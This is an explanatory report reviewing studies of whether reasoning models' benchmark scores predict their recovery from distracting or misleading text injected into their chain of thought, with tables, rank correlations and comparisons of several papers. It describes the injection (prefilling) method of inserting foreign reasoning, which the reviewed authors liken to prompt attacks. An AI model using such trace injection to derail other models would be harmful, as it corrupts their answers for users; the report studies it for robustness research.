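# Whether benchmark scores predict language models' robustness to perturbation and use of guidance

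## What benchmark scores, recovery and guidance each measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) based on all the text so far. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and publish the share that each model solves. During the test, the model works alone and without interruption. In ordinary use, interruptions are common. A search may return an irrelevant page, or the model may receive a half-finished solution from another model, and it has to continue from there. Robustness to perturbation is the ability to reach the right answer despite such a disturbance. Use of guidance is the ability to benefit from added text that is correct and helpful.

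A benchmark score can hide a weakness, so it matters whether scores predict either ability. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, distinguishes plain failure on a task from a subtler kind, in which performance looks adequate but is unstable. A model with this subtler kind of failure can still have an excellent score.

### How a reasoning model answers

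A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or a trajectory. The software developer Armin Ronacher notes that traces "really are just text", which the model produces in the same way as the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual format, in which the trace sits between an opening and a closing marker and the answer follows. Traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers. The model can also go back over its work. In one trace that DeepSeek printed, it stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait" and starts to re-examine its steps.

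Developers instil this habit by training an existing model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples. For reasoning models, distillation means supervised fine-tuning on traces written by another model, the teacher. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way, using about 800,000 examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem without worked examples, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained an early version of its model with rewards only for correct final answers and the required format, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

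In all three methods, the examples or attempts normally run from question to answer with no outside text in between. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, which compares fifteen models, Li and Goyal (2025) call this solo reasoning and ask whether it prepares a model to continue from text it did not write.

### How testers compute a benchmark score

The software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Testers therefore let it try several times and average. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for a single problem:

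pass@1 = (1/k) · Σ pᵢ

Here k is the number of attempts, and pᵢ is 1 if attempt i ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model that succeeds in six of eight attempts at a problem scores 0.75 on it. The benchmark score is the mean of these values over all problems. A score of 50% can therefore mean that the model always solves half of the problems, or that it solves every problem half of the time. The difference matters for a test of recovery, which starts with problems the model "can solve", because someone has to decide whether one success is enough.

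Two mathematics benchmarks recur in this literature. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a US competition for strong high-school students, with two 15-question papers a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems described on Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* page. In both tests, only the final answer is graded. For example, the *MATH 500* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, shows an output that simplifies a trigonometric expression correctly until the last addition, where it gives 8 instead of 9 and so receives no credit.

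Scores on these tests depend on the procedure as well as the model. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested DeepSeek's distilled models with small changes to the set-up. Scores from 32 attempts per problem were generally within about one percentage point of scores from 64. Switching between versions of the AIME files that treat the diagrams differently changed scores by up to 3.9 points. The gap between the first and fifth of Li and Goyal's fifteen models on the 2024 AIME is about the same size (80.4% and 76.3%), so the order among the top models is not very reliable.

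Both benchmarks are also too easy for the best current models. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard had a top score of 98.13% in April 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page has a top score of 99.4%. AIME still appears in developers' reports, such as the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which includes a score on that year's papers, averaged over eight attempts. But much of the testing of the best models has moved to research mathematics. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Benchmarks* that their evaluation platform, MathArena, retired its competition benchmarks and now draws its problems from recent papers. The new problems are far harder, but the model still works on them without anyone intervening, which Dekoninck and colleagues list among the platform's limitations.

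### Placing foreign text inside a trace

The most direct way to study a disturbance is to insert one into the model's reasoning trace. Suppose a model is asked for the area of a rectangle that has a perimeter of 30 cm and is twice as long as it is wide. The model begins, "Length plus width is 15. The length is twice the width, so three widths make 15." The tester stops it there and adds reasoning about something else: "Wait. The train covers 120 km in the first two hours, so its speed is 60 km/h. That leaves 90 km." The tester then gives the model the original question and the altered, unfinished trace, and lets it continue. The model has recovered if it returns to the rectangle, finds sides of 5 cm and 10 cm and answers 50, but not if it works out when the train arrives.

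This procedure is injection (engineers say prefilling), and the inserted text is the steer. In Li and Goyal's notation the model M draws the rest of its reasoning and its answer from

M( · | q, [r_og, r_steer])

where q is the question, r_og is the model's own opening and r_steer is the steer. The formula shows why the method works at all. The model chooses each next token from everything that stands before it, and it keeps no separate record of which sentences it wrote.

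A steer can distract a model or, if it comes from a correct solution to the same problem, guide it. Recoverability is the share of the problems a model can solve alone that it still solves after a distracting steer. Guidability is the share of the problems a model almost never solves alone that it solves when given the start of a stronger model's reasoning. The benchmark score covers every problem in the set, while recoverability leaves out the problems a model fails alone and guidability leaves out nearly all the ones it solves alone. Unless testers use the same problems for every model, they will measure a weak model's recoverability on different problems from a strong model's.

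Reasoning traces also contain foreign text outside experiments. Li and Goyal observe that models working as agents already reason between tool outputs, code results and retrieved documents. Models might also hand over to one another. A large model could do the difficult derivations and leave the arithmetic to a small, cheap one, or an overseer could redirect reasoning that is becoming unsafe. Injection is probably a harsher test than most of these cases. In OpenAI's interface, for instance, a tool's output is kept separate from the model's reasoning, whereas injected text sits inside the trace with no label. A model that follows an injected train of thought might well ignore the same sentences if they arrived as a search result.

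Injection also requires access to the raw trace, which the companies with the strongest models do not provide. OpenAI shows developers summaries and encrypted reasoning items. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude users also see a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". An Anthropic support article adds that, for some accounts and models, the interface returns an error if a developer has altered the text before an earlier block of reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking* page states that customers who use Claude through Amazon cannot use prefilling when the reasoning mode is on.

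Most of the evidence therefore concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are less capable than the leading models. On MathArena, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 54.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%. The models in Li and Goyal's comparison are older and much smaller than Kimi.

### Four meanings of "predict"

The claim that scores predict robustness can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

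- Level: does a score of 80% tell a user roughly what the model will score under disturbance?
- Order: do the models that lead on the benchmark also lead under disturbance?
- Drop: does the score indicate how much a model loses?
- Direction with size: if larger models of a family have higher scores, do they also recover better?

Three invented models show how the second and third can come apart.

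| Model | Benchmark score | Score under disturbance | Drop in points | Share of solved problems kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 5 | 90% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 15 | 77% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 10 | 88% |

(The last column assumes that the disturbance never turns a failure into a success.) The models rank C, B, A on both the benchmark and the disturbed test, so a buyer who wants the most correct answers can rely on the benchmark score. The drop does not follow this order, since B loses the most and A, the weakest model, loses the least. A also ranks first in the last column, which corresponds to recoverability. For these three models, one researcher could correctly report that the best benchmark model is the best under disturbance, and another that the weakest is the most robust.

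The choice of problems can hide this. If testers use only problems that every model solves alone, each model starts at 100%, so its drop is simply 100% minus its score under disturbance. A small model can then score higher than a large one, even though the large one still solves many harder problems when disturbed that the small one never could.

The effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of training. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Among the Qwen-based models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, Li and Goyal found average mathematics scores of 47.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, 64.6% at 7 billion and 72.3% at 32 billion. If recoverability fell along the same series, that would be inverse scaling, in which larger models of a family do worse than smaller ones. A comparison across families cannot establish this, because the larger models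 may also have had different teachers and different data.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

For the questions about order and drop, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The analyst ranks the models twice, for example by benchmark score and by recoverability, and takes for each model the difference d between its two ranks. With n models,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is exact when no two models tie.

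Solo scores on one set of mathematics problems predict solo scores on another very well. Li and Goyal's scores for AIME 2024 and MATH-500 rank the fifteen models in the same order except for small swaps. The squared rank differences add up to 13.5 (the half comes from one tie), so ρ = 1 − 81/3360, or about 0.98. Dekoninck and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between two research-level benchmarks across 28 models, by Pearson's measure, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks.

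Benchmark scores are less reliable for predicting a related ability, noticing that a statement is false. MathArena also gives models false statements to prove, and awards full marks for pointing out that the statement is false. In the October 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on final-answer questions, 83.0% to 79.8%, but scored only 39.8% on the false statements, compared with 77.8% for Opus.

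Rank correlations from a handful of models are very uncertain. With three models there are only six possible orders, so perfect agreement arises by chance one time in six. For larger n, a standard approximation converts ρ to z = ½·ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), and converts the limits back. These are the resulting 95% intervals:

| Observed ρ | With 10 models | With 15 models |
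|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 to 0.86 | −0.02 to 0.81 |

Finding no correlation across fifteen models therefore rules out the near-perfect correlation seen between AIME and MATH-500, but not a moderate positive or negative correlation. These intervals are too narrow if the models are related, because the approximation assumes the models are independent. Four of Li and Goyal's fifteen models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two more are further-trained versions of one of those four.

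## Injecting a distraction: a comparison of fifteen models

Li and Goyal ran the recoverability test on fifteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their results support their conclusion that a high benchmark score does not predict recovery. The results give much weaker support to a second claim in the paper, that stronger models tend to recover worse.

### How the test works

For each model, the test has four steps:

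1. Find problems that the model solves alone, and keep the trace of a correct attempt.
2. Cut this trace after 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its length, at the end of the nearest sentence.
3. On a new line, add "Wait. Let me think" and the first 20% of a trace that the same model wrote for a different problem.
4. Let the model continue, and grade its final answer to the original question.

At the 0% cut, none of the model's own working is left and the trace opens with the distraction.

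In the paper's example, the model should solve an equation, but the inserted text begins a calculation of the age of the oldest sample that carbon-14 can date. The model continues that calculation and answers 350 years.

Li and Goyal took the distraction from the same model's work on another problem for practical reasons. A model that just finishes the inserted reasoning will give the wrong answer, so nobody has to judge whether the distraction was misleading enough. The method needs only one extra trace per problem and requires no assumption about which other models might one day write into the trace. The phrase "Wait. Let me think" imitates how reasoning models interrupt themselves, so the insertion looks like the model's own change of direction.

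The score counts only final answers, so it does not show why a model failed. The model may have solved the wrong problem, returned to the right one and made a mistake, or reached the 32,000-token limit before answering.

### The models and the problems

The mathematics pool has 1,507 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The code pool has 1,762 questions, mostly short programming exercises, from CruxEval, HumanEval, MBPP and EvalPlus. Each model attempts every question eight times. Its benchmark score is the unweighted average of its scores on the separate tests, so the 30 questions from one year of AIME count as much as the 500 in MATH-500.

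The recovery test uses 200 traces and 50 distractions per model. Li and Goyal chose the problems in two ways. The shared subset consists of 200 problems that all fifteen models solve in all eight attempts. The individual subset consists of 200 problems chosen separately for each model, which the model has to solve at least once in eight attempts. Sampling for this subset also favours problems that the model seldom solves, so its score would be well below 100% even without a distraction.

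Most of the models are closely related, and all but R1-Llama-8B are built on some version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The four models whose names begin with R1 descend from DeepSeek-R1, as do DeepScaleR and DeepMath, which both come from R1-Qwen-1.5B. Alibaba itself made the four Qwen3 models and QwQ-32B. It trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning and distilled the other three Qwen3 models from that one and a larger Qwen3 model. The two OpenThinker3 models were trained on traces from QwQ-32B. LIMO-32B was fine-tuned on just 817 selected examples, while AM-Thinking-32B was fine-tuned on 2.84 million and then trained with reinforcement learning.

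The table gives the main results in per cent, in order of mathematics score. The paper has no code results for LIMO-32B.

| Model | Maths score | Maths recovery, shared | Maths recovery, individual | Code score | Code recovery, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 38.6 | 53.3 | 40.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4 | 49.6 | 76.0 | 56.1 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 88.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 74.6 |
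| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 82.4 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 45.8 | 77.7 | 54.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.5 | – | – |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 80.1 | 74.9 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 45.6 | 89.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 68.8 | 87.4 | 67.6 |
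| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 62.6 | 90.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 56.9 | 87.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 60.0 | 89.0 | 59.6 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 25.3 | 89.7 | 43.0 |

### How often the models recovered

On the shared subsets, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average in mathematics and 59.1% in code. Every model solves all of the shared mathematics problems without a distraction, so injecting an irrelevant passage made them fail on about a quarter of these problems.

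Recovery rates varied very widely around the averages. AM-Thinking-32B has the highest mathematics score of the fifteen, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, with about a twentieth of the parameters and a score of 59.9%, recovered 98.4% of the time. LIMO-32B had the lowest recovery rate, 29.3%. With 200 problems per model, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, so the four models between 85.6% and 88.0% can't be ranked reliably. The gap between AM-Thinking-32B and Qwen3-1.7B is far too large to be chance.

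Users could not have predicted from AM-Thinking's published scores that a distraction would hurt its performance. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model scored 85.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which has about twenty times as many parameters. The paper's other headline results, on the 2025 AIME, a programming benchmark and a test of open-ended requests, also come from tests without interference.

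Recovery was lower on the individual subsets, averaging 53.8% in mathematics, but these scores also reflect problem difficulty. A model that returns to the original problem must still solve it, and the individual subsets contain many problems that it usually gets wrong. Li and Goyal break the results down by how often the model had solved each problem alone. Qwen3-1.7B recovered on 91.3% of the problems it had always solved and on 40.9% of those it had solved once in eight attempts. The second figure is far above one in eight, presumably because the altered trace often keeps the opening of the one successful attempt. AM-Thinking-32B recovered on only 28.9% of the problems it had always solved, so problem difficulty does not explain its low recovery.

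### Size and training within families

In two of the families, the larger models recovered less often. Qwen3's recovery rate fell from 98.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 85.9% at 8 billion and 71.8% at 32 billion. The rate was 95.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 model, 85.6% for the 7-billion one, and 79.7% for their teacher, QwQ-32B. Both declines also appear in the shared code results. In each family, the developers trained the largest model with reinforcement learning and the smaller ones on a teacher's traces, so what looks like inverse scaling may reflect the difference in training. On the individual mathematics subset, the 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 model did slightly better than the 1.5-billion one. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also hard to place by size, because it has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. It recovered about as often as Qwen3-8B.

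DeepSeek's three Qwen-based models make a fairer comparison because they had the same teacher. Their recovery rose from 60.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.5% at 7 billion, then dropped to 69.8% at 32 billion, so it does not fall steadily with size. The smallest model was also the worst of the three on the individual subset.

Training matters at least as much as size in these results. QwQ-32B, LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B all started from Qwen2.5-32B, but they recovered 79.7%, 29.3% and 33.4% of the time, respectively. Among the smallest models, DeepScaleR and DeepMath are versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B with further reinforcement learning, and they score seven or eight points higher than it on the benchmarks and more than 20 points higher on recovery. Li and Goyal then trained their own models to test such effects under controlled conditions.

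### Do the two orders agree?

The paper's main table shows how many places each model moves when ranked by recovery instead of benchmark score. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from these printed results.

On the shared mathematics problems, the rank changes, from the lowest benchmark score to the highest, are

+2, +6, +10, +5, +9, +9, −1, −7, +1, −6, 0, −5, −8, −2, −13.

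Qwen3-1.7B, for example, is sixth from the bottom by score and first by recovery, so it rises nine places. AM-Thinking-32B falls thirteen, from first to second last. The squares of the changes add up to 676, and with fifteen models

ρ = 1 − 6 × 676 / (15 × 224) = 1 − 4056/3360 ≈ −0.21.

The same calculation gives the following values for the other results. The 95% intervals use the approximation from the previous section and are too narrow for the reason given there.

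| Recovery results compared with benchmark scores | Models | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, shared | 15 | −0.21 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Maths, individual | 15 | 0.00 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| Code, shared | 14 | −0.40 | −0.77 to 0.16 |
| Code, individual | 14 | −0.17 | −0.64 to 0.40 |
| Maths, shared, without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B | 13 | −0.02 | −0.57 to 0.54 |

(Two models tie at 89.7% on code, so the calculation gives each of them the average of the two places.)

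None of the five correlations is clearly positive, and all are far below the 0.98 between AIME and MATH-500. This is good evidence that scores do not predict recovery, at least for this kind of model and distraction.

In the abstract, Li and Goyal go further and write that stronger models "are often more fragile under distraction", which implies a negative correlation. In discussing the results, they call recovery "largely orthogonal" to solo performance, which implies a correlation near zero. Their main table fits the second description better. Every interval includes zero, and the negative correlation for shared mathematics problems almost disappears without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B. The code results give the most support to a negative correlation, since the three models with the highest code scores recovered between 40% and 48% of the time. But R1-Qwen-1.5B, which had the lowest code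 score, did just as badly, at 40.6%.

Across the fourteen models with both results, recovery in mathematics and recovery in code have a rank correlation of 0.93, so the low correlations with benchmark scores are not due to a noisy recovery test. How well a model copes with this distraction seems to be a trait that is consistent across different problems and that the benchmark score doesn't measure.

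A user might care more about how many correct answers are left after the distraction than about the share a model keeps. Multiplying the benchmark score by recovery on the shared subset gives a rough estimate, which in mathematics is 71% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 59% for Qwen3-1.7B and 28% for AM-Thinking-32B. The estimate is probably too high for all of them, because it assumes that models recover on hard problems as often as on easy ones. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score is 0.43, or 0.84 without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B. For most of these models, then, a higher score would still mean more correct answers after the distraction. But a user couldn't identify the two exceptions from the benchmark scores, and one of them has the highest score of all the models.

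### The importance of the first paragraph

All fifteen models did worst when the distraction came at the start. Average recovery on the shared mathematics problems was 55.9% at the 0% cut, 76.7% at 20%, and between 80% and 81% at the three later cuts. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time at the start and 90.5% at the 60% cut. AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B stayed below 45% at every position.

This surprised Li and Goyal, because the opening of a trace usually restates the question and contains little problem solving. They suggested that the restatement gives the model something to return to later in its reasoning. To test this, they repeated the experiment but always kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace. At the 0% cut, the distraction now came after this paragraph instead of replacing it.

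Average recovery at the 0% cut rose from 55.9% to 84.5%, and R1-Qwen-32B's rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. Averaged over all positions, recovery rose for twelve of the fifteen models, and the overall mean rose from 74.9% to 86.2%. The paper's text says every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B was above 83.5%, but its detailed results give 79.0% for QwQ-32B and exactly 83.5% for Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B each improved by more than 20 points but reached only about 57%.

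The change also makes the correlation with benchmark scores much more negative. The squared rank differences now add up to 934, so ρ = 1 − 5604/3360 ≈ −0.67, with an interval from −0.88 to −0.24. Leaving out AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B barely changes ρ (−0.66). Taken at face value, this is the paper's best evidence that stronger models are more fragile.

The correlation comes almost entirely from a split by size. With the first paragraph in place, the nine models of up to 8 billion parameters recovered between 89.5% and 97.8% of the time, and the six models of 30 billion or more between 56.8% and 84.7%. Within each group, benchmark score barely correlates with recovery (−0.12 among the smaller models and 0.09 among the larger ones). The correlation across all fifteen is strongly negative because the larger models recovered less often and mostly have higher scores. The result is therefore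 better evidence about large models than about high-scoring ones, and it cannot show whether the large models recovered less often because of their size or because of how developers trained them.

A trace cut at 60% or 80% already contains its first paragraph, so a rule to keep that paragraph should have changed nothing there. Yet AM-Thinking-32B rose from 41.0% to 75.0% at the 60% cut, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66.0% at the 80% cut, where eleven of the fifteen models did worse than before. Shifts of 30 points are too large to be chance, so something else probably differed between the two runs, and Li and Goyal do not say what. The rule should matter only at the 0% cut. The correlation there is similar, at −0.64 (it was −0.33 in the original test), and the split by size also appears. But because the difference between the two runs is unexplained, the test needs to be repeated before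 anyone relies on the conclusion.

### Other distractions

A model's own writing might be unusually distracting to it. If so, the test would compare both how distracting the models' texts are and how well the models recover. Length could also matter, because the inserted text is always 20% of a full trace, so models that write longer traces receive longer distractions.

Li and Goyal checked the first point by taking the distractions from five other models, selected at random. Average recovery barely changed, from 74.9% to 74.4%, and its correlation with benchmark scores was almost unchanged at −0.22. R1-Qwen-1.5B changed the most, rising from 60.6% to 68.8%. AM-Thinking-32B stayed at about a third, so it is unlikely that it did badly only because its own traces are long.

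They also doubled the length of the inserted text to 40% of a trace, using the individual subsets and the first four positions. Average recovery at those positions fell only slightly, from 51.4% to 47.5%. The correlation with benchmark scores was 0.13, compared with −0.67 in the first-paragraph experiment, which shows how much the apparent relation depends on details of the test, even with the same models.

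### How far the results reach

Fourteen of the fifteen models come from the Qwen line and many learned from one another, so they provide less independent evidence than fifteen unrelated models would. If student models inherit a weakness from their teacher, several results may amount to a single observation. A comparison of fifteen models from separate developers could well give a higher or lower correlation.

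The shared problems are also easy, because R1-Qwen-1.5B, which solves 21.7% of the 2025 AIME, must get each one right eight times in a row. The comparison therefore excludes the hard problems for which someone would pay for a stronger model. Even a strong model might recover less often on those, because the work is harder to resume.

The distraction is artificial, since a search tool or a second model would rarely insert the start of a solution to an unrelated problem. It would more likely insert a relevant step that contains an error, and a model can only recover from that by checking the step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests seven disturbances, including an unrelated opening, invented facts and incorrect continuations. The choice of disturbance may affect the conclusion, because *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found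 that larger size protected models against many kinds of corrupted reasoning, but not all.

Finally, all fifteen models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The results show that a model can lead its group on benchmarks and still lose two thirds of its correct answers when an irrelevant passage is added, but they don't show how often this would happen with today's leading models.

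## Other tests of recovery inside the reasoning trace, and why their results differ

Three other groups have inserted text the model didn't write into its unfinished reasoning, with seemingly contradictory results. One group found that larger models recover worse from a short irrelevant passage. Another found that nearly all models recover from nearly everything, and that larger models recover best. The third found that the benefit of size depends on the kind of corruption. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group inserted and how much of the model's own reasoning it kept.

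### Recognising an unhelpful thought without recovering from it

Li and Goyal only tested whether models recover. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, also asked whether a model can tell that a passage is useless when someone shows it the passage. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- Uninformative thoughts are handwritten filler that says nothing specific about the question.
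- Irrelevant thoughts come from a model's trace for a different question.
- Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered question. In one example, the question asks for the value of a polynomial at 8, and the thought works out the value of a similar polynomial at 6.
- Incorrect thoughts address the right question but reach a wrong answer. They come from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, which makes many mistakes.

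Yang and colleagues used 2,064 questions from AIME 2024, MATH-500, two sets of science questions (ARC Challenge and GPQA Diamond) and the programming test HumanEval. They mainly tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

When asked directly, most models identified the first three kinds of thought well, and accuracy rose with size. The large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. All of them did badly on incorrect thoughts, although they usually accepted correct ones. They may tend to accept any reasoning that is about the right question.

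For the recovery test, Yang and colleagues put the same thoughts at the start of the trace, before any of the model's own reasoning, and let the model continue. Without an insertion, every model scored above 70% on average across the five datasets. All four kinds of thought lowered the scores, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Models that recognise an irrelevant passage evidently do not always abandon it.

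The researchers also cut the irrelevant thoughts to 10, 33 and 66% of their length. With the 10% version, the smallest model's score was 1.3 times the largest model's. This is a strong form of inverse scaling, because the scores cover all questions and the largest model scored higher without a disturbance. Dividing each score by the model's undisturbed score would measure recoverability more closely and widen the gap. The same pattern appeared in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, with three sizes each. In the R1 models, the pattern was weaker at 33 and 66%, and size made little difference with full-length thoughts.

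Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model after inserting short irrelevant thoughts into its reasoning. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the inserted reasoning. In the other two, it returned to the question but made a mistake. The model re-examined its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it only checked steps within the wrong problem.

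In only 16 of the 30 successes did the model notice during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only while writing its final response, after the trace had ended. The remaining five were correct by chance, for instance on multiple-choice questions. A test that grades only final answers would count all 30 as recoveries.

Two simple remedies had limited effects. Telling the models to look out for mistakes changed scores by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised scores by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Even then, scores for those first two types reached at most about half of the undisturbed level, and the smaller models still coped better with short irrelevant thoughts.

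The cue "let me think again" probably helped most with the complete wrong solutions because these already end in an answer, which the model would otherwise just repeat. After a tenth of an irrelevant trace, the model is in the middle of another problem, and the cue can easily lead it to rethink that problem.

### Disturbing a trace that is already under way

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, by Alexander von Recum, Leander Girrbach and Zeynep Akata, calls this set-up "less realistic and more similar to prompt attacks" because it contains none of the model's own reasoning. Their study starts with a correct trace by the model under test, cuts it at five points (after about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length), changes it in one of seven ways and lets the same model continue.

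Two of the changes should be harmless: adding a correct next step written by another model, and paraphrasing all the reasoning so far. Two add noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three are meant to mislead, using a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or a single sentence that starts a line of thought on an unrelated topic, such as bias in machine learning.

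Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. Each model continued each altered trace eight times and passed if at least five answers were correct. The researchers repeated the test on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

They conclude that the models show "near-perfect robustness in most cases" and that larger models are more robust than smaller ones. The table, taken from the paper's detailed results, shows the percentage of correct answers in mathematics for five of the seven changes when made at the earliest point.

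| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Unrelated sentence | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 86.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 97.1 | 80.4 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 98.0 | 81.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
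| R1-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 83.2 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 48.7 | 93.2 | 99.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 84.7 | 99.1 |

The paper has no results for traces that continue unchanged, so the correct step is the closest it has to a control. Even after a correct step, R1-Qwen-1.5B gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, probably because a model needed to solve a problem only once for that problem to be included in the test. Larger models therefore appear more robust partly because they solve these problems more reliably.

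Compared with the correct step, a wrong step lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on average. The unrelated sentence lowered it by 9.8 points, or 4.6 if EXAONE-Deep-32B is excluded. In the R1-Qwen series, a wrong step lowered accuracy by 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by no more than 1.3 points in the three larger models. The loss from the unrelated sentence did not shrink with model size. It was 2.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.5 at 7 billion, 7.2 at 14 billion and 4.7 at 32 billion.

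EXAONE-Deep-32B shows this difference most clearly. In another test on the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning. EXAONE still answered 99.1% correctly after the fifth, while R1-Qwen-1.5B fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five. Yet a single unrelated sentence near the start made EXAONE fail half the time in mathematics and almost as often on the science problems, where it answered 51.6% correctly.

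They also let one model continue another's trace after a disturbance 30% of the way through. The table shows the percentage of problems on which most answers were correct.

| Model that continues | Start by QwQ-32B | Start by R1-Llama-8B | Start by R1-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.3 | 98.4 | 97.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 93.8 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 67.1 | 67.5 | 65.3 |

The results depend almost entirely on which model finishes the reasoning. QwQ-32B reaches about 98% and R1-Qwen-1.5B about 67%, whichever model wrote the start. Whether another model wrote the text therefore seems to matter little, which agrees with Li and Goyal's finding that models recover about equally often from their own distractions and from other models'. But all the original traces led to correct answers, so the experiment does not show how well a strong model takes over from a weak one that has gone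 wrong on its own.

### Doubt, paraphrase and the cost of recovery

Models often responded to a disturbance with a phrase such as "Wait, no". After an inserted paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution, for example, one model wrote that this had nothing to do with its two-digit number and went back to the problem. To measure this reaction, von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each disturbance. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. This share rose sharply after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended in a correct answer.

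Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of theirs. At the earliest point, paraphrasing lowered R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy to 81.3%, compared with 99.0% after a correct step. Lost content is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because another model judged 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

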